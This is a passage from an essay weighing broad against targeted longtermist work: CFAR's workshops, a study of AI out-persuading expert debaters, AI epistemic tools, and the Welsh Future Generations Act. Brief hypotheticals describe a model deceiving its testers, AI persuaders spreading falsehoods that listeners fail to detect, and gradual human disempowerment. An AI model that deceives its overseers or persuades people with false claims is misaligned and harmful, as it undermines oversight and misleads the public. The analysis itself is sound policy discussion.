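In *The future will be weirder than that* (2026), Dickens objects to imagining a future with both revolutionary AI and today's farm lobby. He thinks either AI progress will slow or superintelligence will change politics and society along with technology. He sees no plausible future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming continues.

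*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* argues that many people prefer food they consider natural and might reject cultivated meat even at the same price. That is a good reason to doubt that equal prices would be enough to end factory farming, but the argument is weaker if cultivated meat becomes far cheaper. Clatterbuck and her co-author accepted that a large price difference could change food culture quickly.

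People's confidence that AI will end factory farming seems to depend partly on the work they do. A commenter on the same post observed that effective altruists outside animal welfare tend to be nearly certain it will, while most advocates see an unacceptably high risk that factory farming survives. The commenter, an advocate, admitted that advocates may want to believe their work still matters. People outside the field, though, have less experience of how often consumers reject the alternatives.

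Animals may still suffer elsewhere if factory farming ends. Vaintrob and West expect technology to replace farmed animals as tractors replaced oxen. Any remaining animals would then mostly be ones people keep for sentimental reasons, especially wild animals. A general concern for animal suffering might help these animals, but a rule about cages would not.

*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* recommends that the movement save more of its money. If cheap cultivated meat removes a major obstacle, advocacy might become two to five times as cost-effective within five to fifteen years. The author puts the probability of this above 20 percent. At 20 percent, and with no improvement otherwise, a dollar spent later would do 1.2 to 1.8 times as much good on average, before any investment returns. But if values become fixed when AI arrives, money saved until afterwards will come too late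 to influence them.

### Whose values can change in time

Michael St Jules, replying to Dickens in the comments on Vaintrob and West's essay, argued that ten years is too short for a large cultural change. He suspects that values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, and less because individuals change their minds. If AI arrives within a decade and people survive, most of them will be today's adults with much the same tastes. Longer lifespans could then prolong those tastes.

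This is a serious problem for campaigns that try to change the whole public before lock-in. It matters less if a small group decides what becomes entrenched. Advocates could persuade the people who write a model's principles, choose its training data or draft a law on AI without waiting for a new generation. But they need access to those people, and the change has to survive later training and decisions.

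The work that gains most if transformative AI arrives soon is therefore broad in its aim but targeted in its timing. Concern for any being that can suffer could help wild animals and species that nobody farms yet, as well as hens. Vaintrob and West also preferred general values to detailed rules about particular animals, because they worried that an AI might preserve farming to follow rules about how to treat farmed animals. But the work has to reach the people who will entrench those values before they do so, and short timelines leave only a few years for that.

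Vaintrob and West thought such work could be valuable for people already well placed to do it, but they advised against moving resources from otherwise promising projects without a stronger case that the results would last. The travel and training experiments do not yet provide that case, since they show that instructions and later training can easily change how a model treats animals. Someone who helps write an AI company's principles has good reason to raise the subject now. A charity without such access can be more confident of doing good through quick improvements for animals, though a longtermist would consider most of that good small.

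## Better public reasoning, from rationality workshops to AI tools

Someone who wants an AI company to adopt better values needs people there who will follow an argument and change their minds. Some longtermists try to improve that ability directly. If people reasoned better, they would presumably handle AI and everything else better, and nobody would have to guess which question will matter most. The difficulty is finding a method that works and does so soon enough.

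### The Center for Applied Rationality

Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and two others founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. It taught techniques for forming true beliefs and acting on them, mostly in residential workshops lasting four or five days. At first it described itself as cause-neutral, meaning it would help people think better about whatever problem they cared about.

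In December 2016 CFAR announced a focus on AI safety. Salamon (2016) wrote in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that general AI would be an enormously big deal if invented, and that efforts to make it safe were shorter of good collective thinking than of supporters. She thought safe AI was a research problem that nobody could yet solve by copying someone else's opinions. CFAR would therefore keep teaching general thinking skills, but mainly to people who might work on the problem, such as machine learning researchers and effective altruists choosing careers. Salamon called this "Brier-boosting", after a measure of forecasting accuracy, as opposed to "signal-boosting", or spreading one's own conclusions.

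The syllabus stayed broad, but the choice of students became targeted. Salamon found this combination hard to express and asked for help with the wording when she tried "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" in a comment on a claim that Zolayvar (2016) posted in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*.

Some supporters objected. A lawyer who had attended an early workshop wrote in reply to Salamon's follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016), that he would probably stop donating. He expected that staff who worked among people worried about AI would be tempted to develop only reasoning methods that led others to worry about AI too. He also thought progress on AI risk was so hard to measure that CFAR would struggle to learn which of its methods worked. He favoured some seminars for AI researchers,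 but thought that increasing AI safety's share of CFAR's effort from half to all would make AI risk worse.

Another commenter answered that a shared purpose has its own value, because people who know that everyone around them is committed to AI safety can rely on one another when making plans. In a reply to *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, a past participant said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, with which it shared offices. Another commenter suggested leaving CFAR as it was and founding a second organisation for AI.

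As safeguards, Salamon promised that CFAR would give students all the information they would want, even if its staff thought some of it was misleading, and would do nothing to them that would work less well if they knew the reasoning behind it.

### What CFAR later said of the results

The lawyer was largely right, by Salamon's own account. In *Comment reply* (2022), she wrote that CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards a kind of rationality that helps with hard problems. Staff kept or dropped classes based on how much they and the students liked them and how the students seemed to change. They paid much less attention to whether a class helped anyone solve a problem in the outside world.

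She had hoped that caring about AI safety would provide that test, but it took too long to find out whether a technique helped. She could see right away whether a workshop had persuaded someone to consider a career in AI safety, and this influenced what she taught.

Her example is a technique called internal double crux, in which a person holds a conversation between their abstract beliefs and their gut expectations until the two agree. Salamon featured it prominently in workshops for computer scientists, largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She now suspects that many people used it to talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. One man who had burnt out doing AI safety work used the technique with her and stopped worrying about burning out again. He returned to the work and burnt out about a year later.

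CFAR did have effects. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon counts about 1,900 guests at its longer programmes and says some went on to work at MIRI or help found the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk. Most donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. The three largest funders listed by the EA Forum had given at least $5.4 million by June 2022, or roughly $2,800 per guest, on top of what guests paid.

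That might be a good price for recruiting AI researchers, but 1,900 people are far too few to improve public reasoning. The clearest benefits came from building a field, which is targeted work, and other recruitment methods might have achieved them too.

This account comes mainly from the recollections of one founder, who has changed her mind about a good deal. Reasoning may still be teachable, since few of CFAR's techniques have been tested in a randomised trial. But the record shows that lateness was not the main obstacle, because a workshop lasts less than a week, and after eight years CFAR still had little idea which of its classes helped people understand the world.

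CFAR resumed workshops in November 2025 after about five years of little public activity. Salamon says it no longer chooses what to teach based on what would help AI safety, and that it would rather close than return to that approach. CFAR missed its fundraising goal but still planned workshops for January and September 2026.

### Why AI might depend on how people reason

CFAR's difficulties leave open whether better reasoning would help with AI if someone found a reliable way to produce it. The argument that it would is a serious challenge to putting targeted work first. Suppose a company's safety team discovers that a new model deceives its testers. The discovery prevents harm only if the board understands it, believes the team and delays the release. If the board refuses, officials may have to intervene, which will be easier if voters also take the danger seriously.

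Suppose a correct warning leads to action only if the people in charge recognise the danger, agree on the facts and trust whoever is warning them. If, to use invented figures, each condition has an independent 70 percent chance of being met, the warning leads to action 34 percent of the time. If each chance rises to 80 percent, that figure becomes 51 percent. Targeted research that produces good warnings would then be worth about 50 percent more, so someone who believes strongly in alignment research also has a reason to want better reasoning.

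But recognising a danger doesn't always lead people to act on it. Two rival companies might agree completely about a risk and both continue, because neither trusts the other to stop. Officials who want to intervene also need institutions that allow them to.

General reasoning skill may also be less useful here than knowledge of AI. In one fairly direct test of whether good general judgement carries over to AI, Todd scored recent forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts had. Someone advising a company's board might therefore do more by teaching its members about AI than by teaching them to reason.

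Even experts on judgement don't always apply what they know. A reply to *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had helped discover the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Yet when he led a team writing a school course on decision-making, the members expected to finish in about two years. Then one of them recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished, and that none had taken less than seven years.

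### AI against expert persuaders

Nobody has measured how much public reasoning affects the outcome of AI development. But the argument depends partly on how well people resist a persuasive speaker who gets the facts wrong, and there is now good evidence on that.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with several kinds of human persuader. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political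 topic.

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
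| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from comparing the coached debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. Among the 275 people in the first two experiments, the researchers found none whose estimated effect reliably exceeded AI's. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

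AI's advantage seems to come from writing more text, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when they were being misinformed, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is worse news than AI's victory over the debaters for anyone counting on voters to recognise a true warning.

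In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered about the policy proposals, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation therefore has little long-term effect on someone's opinions. But a board vote or an election may come within days of a conversation, and the follow-up did not measure how quickly the effect faded.

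The experiments also differ from public debate in important ways. The researchers paid people to take part, and participants heard from only one persuader in each conversation, with no opponent to reply. In ordinary life, people can ignore a message or ask a friend about it. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a persuader people know and trust might do better than a stranger, and that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to believe a warning about a dangerous technology.

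The results therefore support the epistemic argument's claim that people are poor at judging what they hear and that AI can exploit this, but they give less support to broad work as the remedy. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out falsehoods, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems. Influencing those people is targeted work on AI governance.

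### Using AI to shorten the delay

If AI can damage public reasoning quickly, it might also improve it quickly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, urge people working on existential risk to shift towards speeding up useful AI applications. They also advise planning for a world in which thinking is abundant and cheap.

They divide the most promising applications into three groups. Epistemic tools help people anticipate problems and make sense of fast-moving events. Coordination tools might negotiate on behalf of companies or countries and find an agreement that both sides prefer to racing. Tools in the third group address specific dangers, for instance by automating alignment research, and are plainly targeted.

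Many of these tools will appear anyway as AI improves. *AI Tools for Existential Security* claims only that people have some influence over when. Unlike the speed-ups that Todd set aside, building a tool sooner could change the future if people make an important decision after the tool arrives but before it would otherwise have existed.

Greenblatt's estimates of decision importance, which Levin used for the policy student, give a rough idea of how much that is worth. Greenblatt put 25 percent of the importance in 2029–2032. Suppose extra work brings a good forecasting tool forward from the start of 2031 to the start of 2029. If importance is spread evenly across 2029–2032, the work gains two years containing 12.5 percent of the total. A funder who forgot that the tool was coming anyway would credit the work with everything after 2028, or 85 percent, almost seven times too much.

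By the same measure, a slow reform that improved decisions equally from 2037 onwards would cover 40 percent. Being early does not by itself make the tool the better project. But everyone would also have the tool by 2037, so the reform might add much less.

The delay also depends on which part of the technology people work on. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* favours speed-ups that bring benefits soon, because the near future is easier to predict. It also favours general resources, such as good datasets, over software built around one model, which may be out of date when the next model appears.

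### A fact-checker and a coach

Hackenburg and colleagues had to build two such tools to run their experiments, and both give some idea of what is already possible.

The first is an automated fact-checker that extracts the checkable claims from each message and searches the web to verify them. An AI persuader makes 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one about every 23 seconds, which is far faster than a human could check them. The tool showed that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less so, differences that the listeners missed.

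The researchers used these results to analyse the conversations afterwards. They did not test how participants would react to seeing the verdicts as they talked. Listeners might have discounted the false claims, ignored the warnings or stopped trusting the true claims too, and only the first reaction would improve public debate.

The second tool coached the debaters. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

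This is the feedback CFAR lacked, a measured result for every conversation. Within eight hours it changed what skilled people did, but it hardly affected the outcome. Persuading is different from reasoning well, and world-class debaters had less room to improve than most people. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an AI coach will succeed where workshops failed.

Forecasting is a better test of reasoning, because events eventually show who was right. The Brier score that gave CFAR its slogan is the squared difference between the probability someone assigned to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Developers can run an AI forecaster on thousands of questions and find out within months whether a change to it has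 improved its scores.

A commenter on Salamon's announcement pointed out a weakness of the Brier score that matters for catastrophic risks. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1 percent chance and another gave it a one-in-a-million chance, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, a difference of 0.02. Forecasts of 50 and 40 percent would differ by 0.11, although the one-in-a-million forecast was a far worse mistake. With a logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, the first difference is about 40 times the second. Developers who tune a forecaster on the Brier score reward it little for careful forecasts of rare disasters, where such forecasts would be most valuable.

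Either score works only for questions whose answers become known. A forecaster can build a record on elections or company announcements, but nobody can check its estimate of the chance of AI takeover before it is too late. A board would have to assume that skill at the first kind of question carries over to the second, and the superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

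### Adoption, trust and opponents

A tool helps only if the right people use it. *Expanding EA's AI builder community*, written by an admirer of Forethought's proposal, describes a shortage of people who can build a prototype quickly, get it to users and keep improving it. The finished product must also fit into the way officials and board members already work, and ministers who ignore expert advisers may well ignore a program too.

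People who distrust the tools will ignore even correct warnings. But if people trust them too much, whoever controls a tool can mislead its users, and the experiments suggest that users wouldn't notice. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive.

Opponents can use the same technology. A company that wants to discredit a safety warning could have an AI argue against it in millions of conversations, and a negotiating tool could help companies unite against regulation as easily as it could help them slow down. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides used the same system, its developers would still decide which positions it will argue for, and so could tilt the debate.

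Fact-checking probably favours the honest side more than persuasion does, since an accurate checker helps whoever has the better evidence. This assumes that people consult the checker and that its owners don't interfere with its results.

### Within five years

Most of these tools still count as broad work. A good forecasting tool would help a government facing a pandemic or a war as much as one facing dangerous AI, and it would help in many different ways. A negotiating system designed to stop AI companies from racing is closer to targeted work, although the same software might later be used to settle other disputes.

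How soon the work can matter depends mostly on who has to use it. Suppose a forecasting tool takes a year to build and two more to become part of how a few companies and government offices make decisions. Ord's forecast gives a 90 percent chance that transformative AI will take longer than three years to arrive. Kokotajlo's, as Ord reported it, gives about 58 percent if we interpolate as before. For a five-year delay, the chances are 80 and about 45 percent. Improving how schoolchildren reason might take twenty years to affect public decisions, and the chances that transformative AI will take longer than that are about 40 and 15 percent. The November forecasts from the AI Futures Project would lower all of Kokotajlo's figures.

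AI therefore weakens the objection that better reasoning must come too late, at least where a few people make the decisions. For the general public, it shortens the time needed to build tools much more than it shortens the years people take to adopt and trust them.

The stronger objection now is that nobody has shown the tools improve important decisions. A developer could begin to find out within a year by giving an AI forecaster or fact-checker to some teams in a government office but not others and comparing the accuracy of their judgements. Until a trial like that has good results, a longtermist with a strong targeted option has little reason to give it up for this work, though a programmer with a willing user inside a ministry or an AI company has a much better reason to try building such tools.

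## Government reform for future generations in Wales

A good forecasting tool does little for a government that never looks past the next election, so some longtermists would first try to get ministers and officials to plan further ahead on every issue. Wales has attempted this by law, with the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a ten-year review by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Welsh Parliament (Senedd), describes the Act as the first of its kind in the world. The Act is now old enough to give some idea of what such a reform achieves and how long it takes.

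### What the Act requires

About 56 public bodies have duties under the Act, including the Welsh Government, councils and health boards. Each must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven goals for 2050, which cover prosperity, resilience, health, equality, communities, culture and the Welsh language, and global responsibility. They must also follow five ways of working: thinking long term, preventing problems, involving the public, collaborating, and considering how their objectives affect one another.

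A 2050 horizon is short for a longtermist, since many people now living in Wales will still be alive then, and none of the Act's goals concerns human extinction or anything close to it. But the Act is a fair example of broad work, because better planning could help a government with many problems, including ones nobody foresaw in 2015.

Two officials monitor the public bodies. Section 15 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires the Auditor General to examine each body at least once in every reporting period, which follows the Welsh election cycle. The Future Generations Commissioner advises the bodies, does research and makes recommendations.

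The Commissioner's strongest power is a formal review under section 20. A public body under review has to supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it doesn't have to carry them out. Only the first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, has used the power, which she did twice. Her successor, Derek Walker, told the committee that it was "not a strong power". His deputy described the role as a promoter's, weaker than that of a regulator such as the Welsh Language Commissioner. The office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, and a change in accounting rules now prevents it from saving up to pay for reviews.

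Ministers intended much of this weakness. Jane Hutt, the minister then responsible, told the committee that the government had deliberately given people no legally enforceable rights under the Act because it wanted to encourage better decisions rather than punish bad ones. As a further reason for caution, two academics told the committee that Israel had abolished the post of commissioner for future generations, which had the power to delay legislation, after a single term.

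An office like this needs enough power that public bodies can't ignore it, but a strong commissioner gives politicians a reason to abolish the post. As a compromise, the committee recommended letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court over decisions that go against the Act.

### The M4 relief road

The best-known decision linked to the Act concerns the Welsh Government's plan to build 23 kilometres of motorway south of Newport to relieve congestion on the M4. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic wetland with protected wildlife sites. Howe's *Proof of evidence* to the public inquiry built on concerns she had first raised with the government in June 2016.

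The inquiry sat for 83 days. The inspector found a "compelling case" for the road, according to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019), but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road anyway on 4 June 2019. Howe called the decision brave and was pleased that the government had considered the needs of future generations.

Drakeford (2019), in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*, rejected the road because his cabinet had decided in April that the government could not afford it. The road would have cost about £1.57 billion in 2019 prices, and without the money he saw no justification for taking people's land. He added that he would have rejected it even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the Gwent Levels.

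In his letter, Drakeford listed the government's well-being objectives among the things he had considered, but he named the Act in only one paragraph of his reasons, where he checked that a refusal would not breach it. He did not claim that the Act required him to refuse. His predecessor's government had promoted the road while the same duties were in force. *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) reported that Howe and the government still interpreted the law in fundamentally different ways after the decision.

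The Act may have influenced Drakeford by making it normal for ministers to discuss future generations. But the government had declared a climate emergency a few weeks earlier, and the cost alone was enough to stop the road. Howe and other witnesses later told the committee that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision. The M4 case is therefore much weaker evidence for the reform than its fame suggests.

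### Ten years of results

In April 2025 the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, concluded that the Act was influencing how public bodies planned and made decisions, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". His office, Audit Wales, also found that some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration.

The committee agreed in March 2026. Public bodies mostly produced the plans and reports that the Act requires, but several witnesses doubted that this paperwork changed much. The Welsh Sports Association complained that bodies under short-term budget pressure still cut services that had long-term benefits but were not required by law. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials adopt the language of the Act and carry on as before. Walker himself said that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals.

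*Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh Government by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, is more positive. Walker made 50 recommendations in 2025. By July 2026, public bodies had adopted 22 percent of them and accepted another 30 percent. All 13 local boards that bring together councils, health services and other bodies were working on climate risk assessments, up from half before his report.

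These figures come from the office that made the recommendations, and some of the bodies might have acted anyway. The climate assessments are the result most relevant to longtermists, since they prepare for a foreseeable danger. They spread within about fifteen months of the recommendations. An established office can apparently get a specific task done much faster than it can change how a whole government thinks.

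### AI in Welsh policy

Walker has included AI in his strategy for 2023 to 2030. The summary in Knowledge Hub's *Cymru Can* (2024) mentions possible improvements in healthcare, transport and education, and the need to adopt AI in a way that supports human rights and fairness. It also raises the concern that many people in Wales lack basic digital skills.

The government's interests are similar. In the foreword to the Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales*, the economy minister promises economic growth, better public services in Welsh and English, and training for the population. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026) reports that Wales also has two AI Growth Zones and a fast-growing data centre industry. So Welsh policy is mainly about using AI and housing the computers that run it. None of the achievements Walker listed in July 2026 concerns AI.

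This illustrates a drawback of breadth. An office with seven goals and £1.6 million has to divide its attention among many subjects, including wages, food, public health, climate, the Welsh language and AI. The Welsh case is not a fair test of what a similar body could do in Washington or London, because the leading AI companies are not based in Wales and a commissioner in Cardiff has little influence over how they train their models.

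The Act might matter more if larger governments copied it. Walker's office has contributed to discussions at the United Nations and worked with the European Union's commissioner for intergenerational fairness. Jane Davidson, a former minister and one of the Act's original proponents, told the committee that the Foreign Office had described the Act as the greatest soft power Wales has ever had. Influencing AI this way would take even longer, because each new government would first need years to pass its own law and put it into practice.

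### Why safety may depend on government

The Welsh Act has not influenced AI development, but a more general argument for institutional reform does not depend on such influence. The argument is that targeted work on AI cannot succeed without competent governments, so longtermists who care about AI should care about institutions too.

Imagine that researchers find a reliable test for whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. Running the test is expensive and delays each release by three months. Before it protects anyone from a careless company, a government has to do four things:

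- **Understand it.** Officials have to recognise that the test is better than a cheaper one that the companies prefer.
- **Legislate.** Parliament has to require the test before the next dangerous system appears.
- **Enforce the law.** Inspectors need access to the systems and the power to stop a release.
- **Cooperate with other governments.** Otherwise a developer can move abroad, or a rival country can continue without the test.

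A failure at any of these stages can leave the test unused where it is needed most. Wales passed a law but had trouble enforcing it. Its public bodies learned to file the right reports, which was much easier than changing their decisions. AI companies could respond to a weak safety law in the same way.

The argument is strongest if institutions are more likely to fail than research. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that researchers develop a good enough safety technique, and only a 20 percent chance that governments would then get every important developer to use it, so the chance of success is 12 percent. Raising the first figure by ten points adds two points, while raising the second by ten points adds six. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks the research is the harder part would reverse them. The calculation also leaves out cost, and raising the second figure by ten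 points may be far more expensive than raising the first by the same amount.

### The HIV example

Clatterbuck and her co-author at Rethink Priorities use HIV treatment as an example of how politics can undo a technical success. The drugs still work, but the United States has cut much of the aid that brought them to patients in poor countries. They cite an estimate that this political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. That figure matches a projection in *The Lancet* for all American aid cuts, so HIV probably accounts for only part of it.

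The general lesson still holds if the number is smaller. A project that has to succeed in science, economics, culture and politics can fail because of any one of them, and scientists can't overcome a hostile government by inventing a better drug.

But while an HIV patient in a poor country cannot replace a foreign government that stops paying, an AI company can adopt a safety technique without waiting for anyone. It will often want to, because customers dislike systems that disobey them. Governments matter most for techniques that are expensive, delay a release or stop a company from selling something profitable. The imaginary test for deception is one of these, but much alignment research may not produce techniques of this kind.

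The American programme against HIV had run for more than twenty years with support from both main parties, yet a new administration badly damaged it within months. Government reforms could be damaged in the same way, so they have to be in place before transformative AI arrives and also survive until then. Forecasts of when it will arrive only help to judge whether a reform can be made in time.

Clatterbuck and her co-author also suggest that biosecurity work could strengthen the institutions AI will need, because it leads governments to build systems for detecting new diseases and to agree on joint responses. The habit of cooperating might well carry over to an AI crisis. The equipment would be less useful, since a laboratory that detects viruses in sewage can't be used to find out what an AI company is training.

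### When institutions no longer need people

So far, institutions have mattered because they help people use safety techniques. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions could themselves become the danger, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument begins with why governments and economies serve people. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers. People who can withhold their labour have some power even where their votes count for little.

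If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, governments and companies that replace people with it will tend to outcompete those that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies then has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. These changes also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules, and AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment can make those rules seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence through steps that each look reasonable at the time.

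Nobody has observed this process with AI, so the case for it rests on theory and historical comparison. States that rely on oil revenue are a partial analogy, since many depend little on their citizens' taxes and give them little say in government. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If that explanation is right, it is a reason to build good institutions before the new source of wealth arrives.

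Gradual disempowerment would also change the deadline for reform. If people lose influence gradually over decades, a reform that comes a few years after transformative AI could still help, and s in the expected value formula would be well above zero. But reformers would do better to act while governments still need workers and taxpayers, because citizens would have less to bargain with afterwards.

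General laws about the future may offer little protection here. A government that no longer depended on its people could keep publishing well-being objectives every year, just as some Welsh bodies have filed their reports without changing what they do. Kulveit and colleagues propose more specific responses, such as measuring how much influence people still have and limiting AI's influence where it grows too large. Much of what they propose is AI governance, which is targeted work.

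### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue for institutional reform on these grounds tend to treat three claims as one. They assume that the outcome of AI depends on institutions, that one more person can improve those institutions, and that the improvement will come in time. A longtermist needs all three to be true, so confidence in one does not make up for doubts about the others. Someone who is 95 percent sure that AI outcomes depend on institutions, but sees only a 10 percent chance that their own work would improve them and a 10 percent chance that any improvement would come in time, has less than a 1 percent chance of helping.

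The evidence is strongest for the claim that technical solutions depend on institutions. HIV treatment shows that a technical solution can fail for political reasons, and it is hard to imagine rival companies and countries all accepting an expensive safety measure without government. How strongly AI depends on institutions is much less certain. If alignment is easy and profitable, companies may do most of what is needed by themselves. If it is impossible in the time available, better government would help mainly by stopping or delaying development.

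Wales gives some support to the claim that individuals can improve institutions. Davidson and a few allies helped create a law that other countries study, and a small office has persuaded dozens of public bodies to take specific actions. Howe told the committee that merely threatening a section 20 review had sometimes led a body to act. But Davidson was a former minister, and few people choosing a career can expect that kind of access. People also rarely hear about similar campaigns that failed.

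Even a useful office might have effects too small to detect. The Commissioner's £1.6 million is about 0.005 percent of Welsh public spending, so the office would pay for itself if it made that spending 0.005 percent more valuable, a difference no audit could find. The Auditor General told the committee that assessing the Act's value for money would be difficult, if not impossible. Welsh taxpayers have good reason to tolerate an office that needs to improve spending so little to justify its budget, but that doesn't help a longtermist decide whether to work there or on AI.

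### Whose money counts

Advocates of institutional reform also have to answer Ord's point, reported by the EA Forum, that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted work. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total work in an area, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, an extra pound or hour would do tens of thousands of times as much good in targeted work as in broad work.

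The reply is that most of this money pays for running society, and very little for improving how it is run. The difference is unusually clear in Wales, where the public sector spends nearly 19,000 times as much as the office responsible for making it plan ahead, a gap close to the one Ord describes. Most of the £30 billion goes on things like hospitals, schools and roads, and that spending does not make it harder for a new reformer to find something useful to do.

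This does not remove Ord's advantage altogether, because auditors, academics, journalists, campaigners, opposition politicians and many officials also try to improve Welsh government. If their efforts cost a hundred times as much as the Commissioner's office, or £160 million a year, that would still be only about half a percent of public spending. If the same share held for broad work everywhere, an advantage of 20,000 to one for targeted work would shrink to about 100 to one.

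A hundredfold advantage is still large, but reasonable people could disagree by that much about how useful two kinds of work are. The comparison also depends on how narrowly one defines the field. Far fewer people try to improve how governments deal with advanced AI than government in general, so the narrower work, which is also close to being targeted, may be nearly as neglected as alignment research.

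A field can also be neglected because progress in it is difficult. Israel has no commissioner for future generations because its politicians did not want one, and another person campaigning to restore the post would meet the same resistance. Ord's comparison therefore needs an estimate of how likely reformers are to succeed, which cannot be inferred from the amount of money in the field.

### How long Wales took

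The case for general reform is weakest on timing. By May 2012 the Welsh Government had set up a service to change the culture of public bodies. In 2014 it held a national conversation that informed the drafting of the Act, which received Royal Assent in April 2015. Hutt told the committee that the government had planned a twenty-year programme because it knew the change would be slow.

The table counts from May 2012, although the idea is older. It gives the chance that a reform starting now and moving at the same speed would reach each stage before transformative AI. As in earlier sections, these chances are interpolated from Ord's forecast and from Kokotajlo's forecast as Ord reported it.

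| Stage | Years | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in force and first Commissioner appointed (2016) | 4 | 84% | 50% |
| M4 decision (2019) | 7 | 68% | 38% |
| Auditor General finds some good practice but no system-wide change (2025) | 13 | 48% | 24% |
| End of a twenty-year programme, if it began in 2012 | 20 | 40% | 15% |

On Ord's forecast, the chance that such a reform would, before transformative AI arrives, get as far as Wales had by 2025 is about one in two. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it is about one in four. A reform that got that far in time would produce some good practice in a minority of decisions, with no known effect on AI.

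Another country might go faster by copying what Wales has learned. If it reached the stage Wales reached in 2025 in half the time, the chances would rise to about 71 and 39 percent. But Wales was a favourable place to try, because it has only about three million people and the same party led its government from before the Act until 2026. Even fixing the Act will take years, as the committee wants the new government to review it by June 2027 and make any changes before the next Welsh election in 2030.

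The delay is much shorter for someone who works inside an existing institution. Walker's recommendation on climate risk took only about fifteen months to reach every local board, because he already had an office, a legal right to a reply and people who took his calls. A project that takes fifteen months has a better than 90 percent chance of being in time on Ord's forecast, and about an 84 percent chance on Kokotajlo's. A civil servant who can move to the team that advises ministers on AI could work at roughly this speed. A campaigner who wants parliament to pass a Future Generations Act first would need either a long AI timeline or a good reason to think the law would reach AI policy sooner than it has in Wales.

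## Technical alignment research

The best-known alignment technique took more than four years to get from a paper into a product, about as long as Wales took to bring its new duties into force. The argument for targeted work, however, assumes that alignment research takes effect faster than reforms like the Welsh one.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

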